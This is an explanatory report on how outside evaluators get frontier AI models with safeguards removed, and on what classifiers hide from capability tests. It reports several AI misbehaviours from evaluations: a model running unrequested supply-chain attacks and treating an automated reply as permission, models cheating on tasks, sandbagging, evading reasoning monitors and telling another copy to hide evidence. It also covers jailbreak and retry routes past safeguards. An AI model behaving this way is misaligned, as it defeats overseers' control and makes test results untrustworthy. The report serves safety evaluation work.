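# Access for outside safety researchers to frontier AI models without safeguards, and the effect of government approval

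## What is access to a model without safeguards, and who asks for it?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large general-purpose AI models and sell access to them through chat apps and APIs, which let customers' programs send prompts to the company's servers and receive answers. These developers keep their most capable ("frontier") models closed, meaning that outsiders cannot download the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Developers also add safeguards that limit what each model will do for users. For example, a request for a working cyberattack will normally be refused or blocked.

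Access without safeguards means that a developer lets an outsider use a model with some or all of its safeguards removed. Many of the people who want it are testers who need to know whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A model's refusal to help is poor evidence of whether it could. Others study how models behave, or want the strongest available model as a research assistant, and the safeguards interfere with their work. Because the models are closed, all of these people need the developer's consent. Since June 2026, some of them have also needed the consent of the United States government.

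The phrase "without safeguards" is imprecise. Developers seldom remove every layer of safeguards at once, so two outsiders who both claim such access may be using models with quite different safeguards removed.

### The layers between a user and the model

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which adds an interface, safety filters and a setting in which people use it. Under this distinction, trained refusals are part of the model, and all other safeguards are added around it.

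A developer first trains a network to predict text, then trains it to act as an assistant, which includes teaching it to decline harmful requests. The refusals are in the model's weights, so the developer can't turn them off with a setting and has to make another version of the model to remove them. If the developer changes only the model, the new version will attempt a dangerous request, but a filter elsewhere in the system may still block the answer before it reaches the user.

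Those filters are mostly classifiers, separate models that read the prompt (an input classifier) or the answer (an output classifier) and block restricted subjects. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, work in two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A probe, a small detector that reads the numbers the model computes internally, screens all traffic. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model, and the results from both stages determine whether to block. When a block occurs in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles the request instead and the user sees a notice. A program that calls the main API receives a reason for the refusal, unless its owner has opted in to the same fallback.

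Classifiers are the easiest safeguard to remove, since the developer can turn them off for one account without changing them for anyone else. The model still has its trained refusals, so it may still refuse a request that looks plainly malicious.

Monitoring mostly works after the fact. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and models of similar capability for 30 days so that it can find new jailbreaks (ways of getting round the safeguards) and attacks spread over many requests. This appears to include testers' questions. Removing monitoring would not change the model's answers, but the developer would lose its chance to notice misuse and stop it.

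Account checks determine which other safeguards apply to a user. *GPT-5.6*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's description of the safeguards on its GPT-5.6 models, which include account-level signals and differentiated access alongside trained protections and real-time checks. OpenAI adapts the mix to what each model can do. When a developer removes a classifier for a vetted security firm, it in effect relies on the account check instead, trusting the customer rather than inspecting each request. Without account checks, everyone would get the same guarded model if the classifiers stayed, and if they were removed too, anyone who signed up could have the access that only vetted firms have now.

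### Base models, helpful-only models and classifiers switched off

A base model is a network that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It has not yet been trained to be an assistant, so it has no trained refusals, but it is also awkward to use. Given a question, it may continue with more questions instead of answering. Base models are suited to research into what later training changes, but they are a poor substitute for a finished product when studying what an attacker could do with one.

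A helpful-only model has been trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Developers use such models themselves. For the model behind Fable 5, Anthropic used a helpful-only version in its biological and chemical red-teaming (experts playing the attacker) and its uplift trials (which measure how much the model helps people with a task). That version was an earlier snapshot than the released model. Anthropic did not directly compare the two but expects their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar, so applying the results to the released model relies on that assumption. The helpful-only version also tended somewhat to consider refusing, or to underperform, on a small fraction of the harmful or dual-use biology tasks, so some refusal behavior may have remained.

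Another form of access is to a released model with its classifiers switched off, which can have exactly the weights that customers use, trained refusals included. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests models this way and can disable developers' cyber filters as a trusted testing partner, according to its *Incident Report* on an evaluation from July 2026. How much the remaining refusals matter depends on the request. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which it offers with some classifiers lifted, refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as Anthropic's other recent models, but still helped with security work common to attackers and defenders. Anthropic used a separate helpful-only version to test for influence campaigns.

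Published accounts often do not distinguish clearly between these versions. METR (2026), an American non-profit that tests how much models can do on their own, reports receiving a "railfree" version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but does not define the word, so it is unclear whether that version lacked refusals, classifiers, or both. Anthropic's system card describes Claude Mythos 5, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5, as the model "without safeguards", while the company's launch post more accurately describes the safeguards as "lifted in some areas".

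### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic offered a single set of weights as two products at the same price per word. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (using one model's answers to train a rival) and frontier language model development. Claude Mythos 5 went without the cyber classifiers to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic had begun in April for cyber defenders and providers of critical software. When a Fable classifier fires, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Opus lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

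"Mythos 5" covers more than one configuration. Anthropic planned a second programme for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cyber safeguards still on. A biologist and a security engineer could then both have Mythos-class access, but the cyber safeguards would apply only to the biologist, and the biology and chemistry safeguards only to the engineer. The 30-day retention of traffic applies to both.

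Fable and Mythos hardly differ in ordinary use. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable performed essentially as Mythos did. The two differ greatly on restricted subjects. ExploitBench tests whether a model can build working exploits for known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Anthropic found that Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts on this test, after 27 turns on average. It published no separate cyber results for Fable because Fable's performance on such tests was nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8.

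UK AISI tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5 (versions saved during training) to learn what the model could do in an attack. It also tested the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards to learn how well they held. Safeguards can only be tested on a model that has them, but an evaluator with access only to that model cannot see everything it could do without them.

### Early access is a separate question

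Access without safeguards is different from pre-release access, which means only that testers get the model before launch. Testers often get both together because, to decide on a release, the developer wants to know the worst the model could do, and that means testing it without refusals and filters. Testers may also receive an early checkpoint before the final classifiers exist. Before the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, METR had the final checkpoint, the railfree version and the raw chain of thought, which is the unedited reasoning the model writes before it answers.

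Early access and access without safeguards can each occur alone, so a promise of early access does not imply that refusals or filters will be removed. Some of Anthropic's business customers tried Fable 5 before its launch, presumably with the safeguards on, since Fable is the guarded product. In late July 2026, UK AISI was running both Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with cyber classifiers disabled, weeks after their developers had announced them. Anthropic's outside evaluators may get a version with harmlessness training, a version without it, or both.

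### The outsiders

Government institutes are the outside testers with official standing. UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, exists to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It has been building its testing team since November 2023, and Hurel and colleagues count 30 models that it assessed between 2023 and 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. The government refocused CAISI's mandate on national security in 2025.

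The private evaluator METR focuses on how long and complex a task a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research, also a private evaluator, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Both had early access to GPT-5.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Such groups' findings can inform a launch. For example, Anthropic used METR's results on a pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5 in its own risk assessment.

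Safety research organisations do not have to judge whether a model should be released. Redwood Research, for example, works on AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of a model safely even if it is trying to subvert the controls on it. Academics are the most varied group. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed the literature and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. They found that lack of access to the relevant models frequently held research back, but that the kind of access that would have helped differed greatly between research areas.

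### Studying a model and working with one

Much of that variation comes down to whether the researcher wants to study the model or to use it.

Which version of a model a researcher needs depends on the question. Researchers testing for dangerous capabilities need as few safeguards as possible, while those testing how well the safeguards hold need them switched on. Those studying propensities, such as whether the model deceives its users, probably need the weights that customers will get, because a helpful-only version has had different training and may behave differently. Researchers also need the same version to stay available so that others can repeat the experiment, and they may need to examine the model's internals, but they do not always need the newest model.

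A researcher who uses a model as a tool to write code, run experiments or review arguments needs the most capable model available, for months, at a price and rate limit that allow heavy use. A two-week evaluation window before a launch would be nearly useless to them, even with every safeguard removed. The model's internals and most of its trained refusals matter little for this work, but a classifier triggered by the subject of the research can get in the way. Anthropic describes Fable's classifier on frontier AI development as narrow, aimed at things like pretraining pipelines and AI chip design, and expects it not to affect most AI research. Still, a safety researcher who trains small models from scratch does work close to what that classifier targets, and one who builds tests for sabotage writes code that a cyber classifier could easily flag as an attack.

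### How deep the access goes

Access also varies in depth. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts this depth into levels. Black-box access lets an outsider send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought, but not see the model's internals. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or the right to fine-tune the model (train it further on the outsider's own data). White-box access gives full access to the model's internal computations and its classifiers, and lets the outsider set the objective when fine-tuning.

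Helpful-only models and disabled classifiers both count as black-box access in this scheme, so an institute can use a model with every safeguard off and still see nothing of how it works inside. The two dimensions overlap in fine-tuning, because an outsider who may train the model on any data can train away its refusals without asking for a helpful-only version. Charnock and colleagues point out that an API can offer some of the tools for deeper access while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

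### Two decisions

Developers alone used to decide who got access, to which version, how deep it went, how long it lasted and under what contract. For the most capable models, a government may now have a say too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The Atlantic Council reports that when the department lifted the order, Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations. An outsider who wants to use that model may therefore need approval from both Anthropic and the US government. UK AISI, which is not a US organisation, was still running Mythos 5 in late July, so the limit evidently left some room for exceptions. Other outsiders have no way of knowing how much, because Anthropic and the department negotiated the terms in private.

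## What do safeguards hide from someone testing a model?

A model can fail a test of a dangerous ability because it can't do the task or because a safeguard stopped it. The score is the same either way, so a tester who counts blocked attempts as failures may get a false negative, concluding that the model lacks an ability it has. Anyone who gets past the safeguard can still use that ability.

### An invented example

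Suppose a test has 100 cyber tasks, and a developer considers any model that can solve at least 50 of them dangerous. The model being tested can solve 60. Its classifiers block 40% of attempts, at the same rate for tasks it can solve as for tasks it can't. They therefore block 24 of the 60 tasks it can solve, and the tester reports a score of 36%, well below the threshold, although the model would score 60% without the classifiers.

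A tester who can see which attempts were blocked can easily correct this error by leaving out those 40, which gives 36 successes in 60, the correct 60%. But this works only if the blocks fall evenly across easy and hard tasks, and with a real classifier they probably won't. Hard tasks tend to look more like real attacks and take more steps, so a classifier is more likely to block them.

For example, the model might be able to solve 40 of 50 easier tasks and 20 of 50 hard ones.

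| | Easier tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 40 blocks, spread evenly | 48% | 24% | 36% |
| 40 blocks, all on hard tasks | 80% | 8% | 44% |

When all the blocks fall on hard tasks, the overall score gets closer to the truth, at 44% instead of 36%, but the score on the hard tasks drops to 8%, so the error there doubles from 16 percentage points to 32. The hard tasks matter most for judging danger, since plenty of people and older models can already do the easier ones. This tester would conclude that the model is good at routine work and close to useless for a serious attack. Leaving out the blocked attempts no longer helps much, because it gives 44 successes in 60, or 73%, which is too high, and leaves only ten hard tasks to judge by.

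Long tasks make this worse because a single block can end an attempt that was going well. If each step of a 32-step attack has a 5% chance of triggering a block, a model that would otherwise succeed every time will finish only about 19% of its runs (0.95^32). These numbers are invented too, but Fable 5's flagged attempts on ExploitBench look similar, getting through 27 turns on average.

Some safeguards return an answer instead of an obvious block, so a tester can miss them. A model trained to refuse some requests may give a vague or half-finished answer, which a grader will mark as a failure. When a developer passes blocked requests to an older model, as Anthropic does in its apps, a tester who overlooks the notice scores the wrong model.

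### Cyber tests with the classifiers off

Evaluators usually have the classifiers switched off. UK AISI describes this as standard in its cyber testing, because it wants to know the most a model can do. Anthropic also says it is standard to run cybersecurity evaluations without the cyber safeguards used in its released models.

Published results don't always make clear which configuration was tested, though. In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months before Mythos 5, on a cyber range (a simulated network built for attack exercises) called The Last Ones. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps.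 The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had never completed Cooling Tower.

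Neither post states which safeguards were on. The cyber classifiers were probably off, given what UK AISI later said about its standard practice. There may have been no public set of classifiers to remove, since Anthropic decided to give Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners rather than release it generally. The Decoder reports that the partners received the same checkpoint UK AISI tested in May, but that doesn't show which safeguards were on for either group.

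The effect of the model's trained refusals is also unknown, which makes its failures harder to interpret. Mythos Preview left seven of its ten April attempts unfinished. It might have lacked the ability, run out of budget or declined to continue. Budget is a plausible part of the explanation, because each run was limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and UK AISI found that performance was still improving up to that limit.

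A tight token budget can therefore also produce a false negative, even with every classifier off. UK AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens on its shorter cyber tasks, to keep results comparable between models. Without that cap, recent models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. Scores can also be too high, because a model that cheats may get credit for a skill it doesn't have. In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

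UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. It published the results on 1 December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. UK AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so Sol's failures probably reflect a real limit on its abilities in that set-up. With the safeguards on, all three models might have scored zero, which would have hidden the improvement from one generation to the next.

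A real company with a good security team would be a harder target than Zero Energy, which had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond to an attack. A configuration mistake also let the models start further inside the network than UK AISI intended. But Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI regards the results as showing the models' minimum capabilities. More tokens, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could all have improved the results.

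### What a model does without being asked

The range tests measure whether a model can carry out an attack when told to. Classifiers can also hide a model's tendencies, such as attacking things nobody told it to attack.

UK AISI looked for this in a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra and published its findings on 28 September 2026. It tested the model in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, and counted how often it went outside the scope of its assignment and completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software other people rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

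UK AISI then reworded its instructions to confine the model to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

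UK AISI says OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this kind of behaviour. If they had been on, some of these runs would presumably have ended early, and the testers would have seen fewer completed attacks even though the model's tendencies were the same. How many fewer is unknown, because every model in the published comparison, including Astra, was tested without classifiers.

The 29.2% also doesn't estimate how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. UK AISI drew on earlier incidents to design the test, and the model received a summary of previous failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*. That could easily lead a model to try routes it otherwise wouldn't. By contrast, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour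 as Sol.

Both findings can be true, because Astra may behave better than Sol in everyday coding and worse when it is stuck on a difficult security problem. Someone deciding whether to let Astra run security tests unsupervised should probably give more weight to UK AISI's result, since its scenario is closer to that job.

UK AISI says the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and changed its behaviour. It's hard to say which way this would bias the result, because a model might attack more freely if it believes nothing is real, or be more careful than usual if it believes it is being tested.

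### What fine-tuning and a view inside the model add

Even with the classifiers off, a model may refuse some tasks or do them badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can check for both by briefly fine-tuning the model on examples of similar tasks done well, then running the test again. If the score rises sharply after a handful of examples, too few to teach a difficult skill, the model probably had the skill already. Longer training weakens this inference because it may teach the model something new.

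Fine-tuning can also reveal how durable a safeguard is. One way to make a biological model safer is to remove dangerous data before training. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. A tester who could only send prompts would have seen that the filtering worked but not that fine-tuning might undo it, and so would have overestimated the protection, since anyone can download these models' weights and fine-tune them.

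It is harder to tell from the outside whether a model is sandbagging, because a model that underperforms on purpose can look just like a weaker model. In December 2025, UK AISI published a comparison of ten detection methods in an auditing game, where one team prepares models, some with a hidden problem, and another team tries to find which ones have it.

The model's written reasoning helps somewhat with this. UK AISI could tell from it that Astra suspected an automated reply and went ahead anyway, which Astra's actions alone would not have revealed. But a model doesn't have to write down everything that affects its behaviour. OpenAI concluded in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade its monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. Those findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor, so they show that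 it can do so more than that it tends to. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra evades such monitoring better in some tests and shows more signs of recognising evaluations, according to passages of OpenAI's system card quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

If written reasoning becomes less reliable, access to the model's internals becomes more useful. A tester with white-box access could train a probe to detect when the model treats its situation as a test, then weaken that internal signal and see whether the model behaves differently. In the Astra case, this might show whether simulation awareness had raised or lowered the 29.2% figure. The answer would still be uncertain, because probes make mistakes and a probe that works on one kind of test may not work on another.

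### Should testers stick to the version the public gets?

A reasonable objection to testing without safeguards is that testers should evaluate the model with its safeguards on, because that is the only version the public can use. Headlines about a test without safeguards may also lead people to think that ordinary customers can buy the version tested.

OpenAI made a similar point about Zero Energy, saying that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has stricter protections against high-risk cyber requests, with extra vetting for anyone who wants broader access (TRT Haber, *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). UK AISI also says that real attackers would face the model's safeguards and monitoring, would first need to get into a network, and would have to avoid or outpace its defenders. The objection is right that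 GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score doesn't measure how likely it is that one of OpenAI's customers could break into a company.

But in December 2025 the British government reported that every system UK AISI had tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request, had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is a roughly 40-fold improvement, but several hours is not much for a determined attacker. Jailbreak resistance also doesn't improve with every new model. OpenAI saw it get worse in both of its GPT-6.2 models and adjusted their refusal boundaries in response, according to the system card that thezvi quotes.

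Attackers can also try again after a block. In the invented example, suppose each new attempt has the same 40% chance of being blocked. With two tries at each task, the guarded system's score rises from 36% to 50.4%, slightly above the danger threshold, and with three it reaches 56%. Monitoring and account checks exist partly to catch people who do this, but a tester who allows only one try per task will underestimate what attackers can get from even the public version.

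Safeguards can be broken, but developers can also lift them, as Anthropic already does with some of Mythos 5's safeguards for chosen customers. UK AISI points out that nobody can enforce safeguards on open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies that no developer can monitor. In mid-2026 it found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It has also said that open-weight models with cyber abilities comparable to those seen in Zero Energy may appear in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Testing today's closed models without safeguards therefore also gives early warning of the abilities that anyone may soon be able to download.

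Developers' own use of their models is another reason to test without safeguards. OpenAI says that a model as capable as Astra needs protection during development and before deployment, against malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model itself. Testing the public product covers only some of these stages and threats.

OpenAI's staff may not work with an unguarded model day to day, because the controls on internal use of GPT-6.2 are similar to those on external use, according to thezvi's reading of the system card. But developers do run less restricted versions for some purposes, such as Anthropic's cyber evaluations, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed internal test runs that reached real systems.

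Another problem with the objection is that developers decide which safeguards a model needs by first measuring what it can do. OpenAI first concluded that Astra's cyber abilities met its "critical" threshold, and that conclusion determined which safeguards were required. A developer that tested a model only with its safeguards on could get a low score because of them and then conclude that they were unnecessary.

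Finally, measuring how well a safeguard works requires testing the model both with and without it. A score of 36% with safeguards could come from a model that can solve 60% of tasks, behind a classifier that stops two-fifths of its successes, or from a model that can solve 40%, behind a classifier that stops a tenth. If the classifier failed, only the first model would cross the danger threshold. A tester can't tell from the guarded score alone which model produced it. Testing without safeguards would distinguish the two, but the tester also needs the guarded score to measure how much protection the public actually has.

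## How have outside evaluators obtained models before release, and how good was the access?

Outside evaluators have almost always obtained unreleased models by agreement with the developer, which chose the evaluators and set the terms. Since 2024 they have typically had between three working days and three weeks with a model before its launch. Much less is public about which safeguards the developers removed. METR, which evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, is one of the few evaluators to have published any of this information, and it published only part.

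The quality of access depends on more than whether safeguards are removed. An evaluator who has a helpful-only model for three days may learn less than one who has a guarded model for a month and can read the developer's own test results. Charnock and colleagues therefore rate access on three scales: how far the evaluator can get into the model (the black-box, grey-box and white-box levels described earlier), how much the developer tells the evaluator about the model, and how long the evaluator has access.

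### Model, information and time

The information can cover the training data, the set-up in which customers will use the model, the developer's own tests or the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues grade disclosure of each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For the developer's own tests, minimal disclosure is an assertion, such as a yes or no on whether any internal result contradicts the evaluator's findings. Substantial disclosure also describes the methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. Comprehensive disclosure includes full reports and transcripts, which the evaluator can check for mistakes.

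Evaluators with three weeks or less mostly have to run tests they already have, and tend to find only the obvious problems. With 20 business days or more, they can write tests for the new model, fix the ones that break and repeat runs to reduce noise. But if they start early, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version they test may differ from the one it releases.

Charnock and colleagues combine the scales into three access levels, partly to help define the "appropriate" access that the EU requires for evaluators. At AL1, the lowest, the developer provides black-box access that includes training checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the chain of thought and a way to turn the classifiers off. The evaluator gets at least 20 business days and mostly minimal information, though somewhat more about the safeguards. This is enough to estimate the model's maximum capabilities, measure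 how much the classifiers block, and use the chain of thought to tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it. But an evaluator who can only send prompts can test only a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and may easily miss a backdoor, meaning a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input.

AL2 adds grey-box access, which includes fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, the classifiers' responses, and log-probabilities (the model's probabilities for each possible next word). Log-probabilities help most with rare behaviour. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who relies on sampling alone would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can supply the answer and calculate its probability from the probability of each successive word. This only works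 for wordings the evaluator thinks to check, so sampling is still necessary.

AL3 adds white-box access, full internal reports and more than 20 business days. The evaluator could look inside the model for signs of deception or deliberate underperformance that never appear in its output. Researchers have shown that these methods are useful on open models, but in January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed one. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers.

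Deeper access can partly make up for a short test, since log-probabilities reduce the number of samples needed. Richer information can also help evaluators interpret their results faster, although in a very short test they may not have time to review much of it. But some backdoors are very hard to find by prompting alone, even with extensive documentation, and are easier to find with white-box access.

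Almost every documented case falls short of AL1 on time alone. Charnock and colleagues equate AL1 with current best practice, but they also report that evaluators usually get days rather than weeks. An evaluator with a helpful-only model for three weeks and one with a chat window for a weekend would both be below AL1. Grading each case on the three scales separately is more informative than giving it a single level.

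In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Under AEF-1, evaluators should have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are evaluating. Where relevant, they should also get the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), information on the training process and data, earlier internal results and known vulnerabilities. The Forum recommends fine-tuning access for models that users can fine-tune. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the standard as calling at least 20 business days "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. A week of prompting could be enough under AEF-1 for a minor update, and developers have plenty of room to argue about what counts as minor.

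### The early cases

METR's list of its own evaluations starts with GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023, when METR was still called ARC Evals. OpenAI had begun recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but did not publish how long each expert had access.

Governments' testing of models before release became more regular in 2024. The American institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before and after release, and in December it and UK AISI published a joint pre-deployment test of OpenAI's o1. The same month, OpenAI invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models, with OpenAI deciding whom to accept.

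Evaluators had little time. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven days with a GPT-4.5 checkpoint in early 2025. These figures come from miclchen, who compiled them from system cards and evaluators' reports with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and only spot-checked them, so individual entries may be wrong. For o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, OpenAI's system card gives 15 days and METR's report gives three weeks, which would match if OpenAI counted working days.

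### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

METR received a first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, after about 17 working days. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. If METR kept its access until the day before launch, it had the model for 20 working days, which would meet the time requirement for AL1, but nobody has published whether it did. Even so, this is apparently the longest documented period of access before any recent launch.

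METR could also read GPT-5's reasoning, and it used an AI reviewer to search that reasoning for signs that the model was underperforming on purpose. Both made METR's results easier to trust. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and it found many cases of cheating.

Reading a model's reasoning is only useful if the developer hasn't trained the model to hide things in it, and an outsider can't see the training. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about anything that could make the results misleading. OpenAI's answers for GPT-5 are confidential, but METR published a summary of similar assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. OpenAI said it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and had put no direct training pressure on the model to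 disguise misaligned reasoning. It also said it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

METR did not independently check OpenAI's checklist answers and assumed they were true. They count as minimal information on Charnock and colleagues' scale, because OpenAI asserted them rather than demonstrating them. The answers are still useful because a false reply to a direct written question would have been a lie to METR, whereas without the checklist OpenAI could have left the matter out.

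For GPT-5, METR had black-box access with the reasoning visible, minimal information on the developer's own testing, and close to adequate time. We don't know what safeguards METR's version had. The November evaluation was similar but shorter, with nine working days between the first checkpoint and METR's preliminary findings.

### From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave UK AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025 and launched the model on 29 September, which left UK AISI five working days for testing. Apollo Research had less than a week. Anthropic acknowledged that the notice had been fairly short and the turnaround very rapid.

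The short access period was a particular problem for this model. Apollo found low rates of deception but was concerned that the model might be behaving well because it recognised the tests. To find out, an evaluator would need to build scenarios the model takes for real, examine its internals, or at least check the findings against the developer's full transcripts, all of which are hard to do in a week. The case rates as black-box access for about a quarter of the time Charnock and colleagues require at AL1. The information provided to Apollo and the state of the safeguards are unknown.

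Opus 4.5 followed in November. UK AISI had eight days with it, and CAISI had a one-week window that included at least two or three days of red-teaming. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic launched on 5 February 2026. Apollo received a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and a second two days later. It judged that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, and gave no formal assessment.

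Apollo's decision is the clearest evidence that short access periods do damage, because it left no result at all. Usually the damage is invisible, since an evaluator publishes what it found and nobody knows what it would have found with another month. Anthropic still lists a section called "External testing from Apollo Research" in the system card's table of contents, so anyone who counts such headings would overestimate how much outside testing the model received.

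Government institutes have had better access when testing safeguards than when testing models. Before 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their classifiers to attack. They also shared the classifiers' scores, known vulnerabilities and details of how the safeguards were built. On these points, the institutes had the access that Charnock and colleagues expect at AL2. Developers have an incentive to be generous here because they can use the testers' findings to fix vulnerabilities before launch.

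### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR confirms in its report that it had a "railfree" version through the API, the final checkpoint, and the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also supplied a guide to help outside assessors set up Codex, its software for running the model as a coding agent. OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR project, shared benchmark scores, and told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company.

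This model access is near the top of the black-box range. The railfree version might be a helpful-only model or one with the classifiers off, and AL1 includes both. The information provided goes beyond the GPT-5 checklist because incident reports describe what the model did. METR does not give the number of days, so we can't tell whether the evaluation reached AL1.

The main measurement failed anyway. METR tried to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled human would take) that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on what one does with those attempts:

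| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Better access to the model would not have helped much, because the problems were the tasks themselves and Sol's tendency to exploit them. METR also does not publish a separate result for the railfree version, which might have shown whether the safeguards affected the score.

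METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR therefore relied more on what OpenAI told it than on its own test for the question that mattered most for the launch.

OpenAI also gave METR incident reports, some of which described attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents, since a company that notices crude deception has some chance of noticing worse. But METR added that if later models show fewer such problems, they may only have become better at evading the monitoring. It says a traditional evaluation before launch can't determine whether that has happened, because the evaluator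 would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### The record so far

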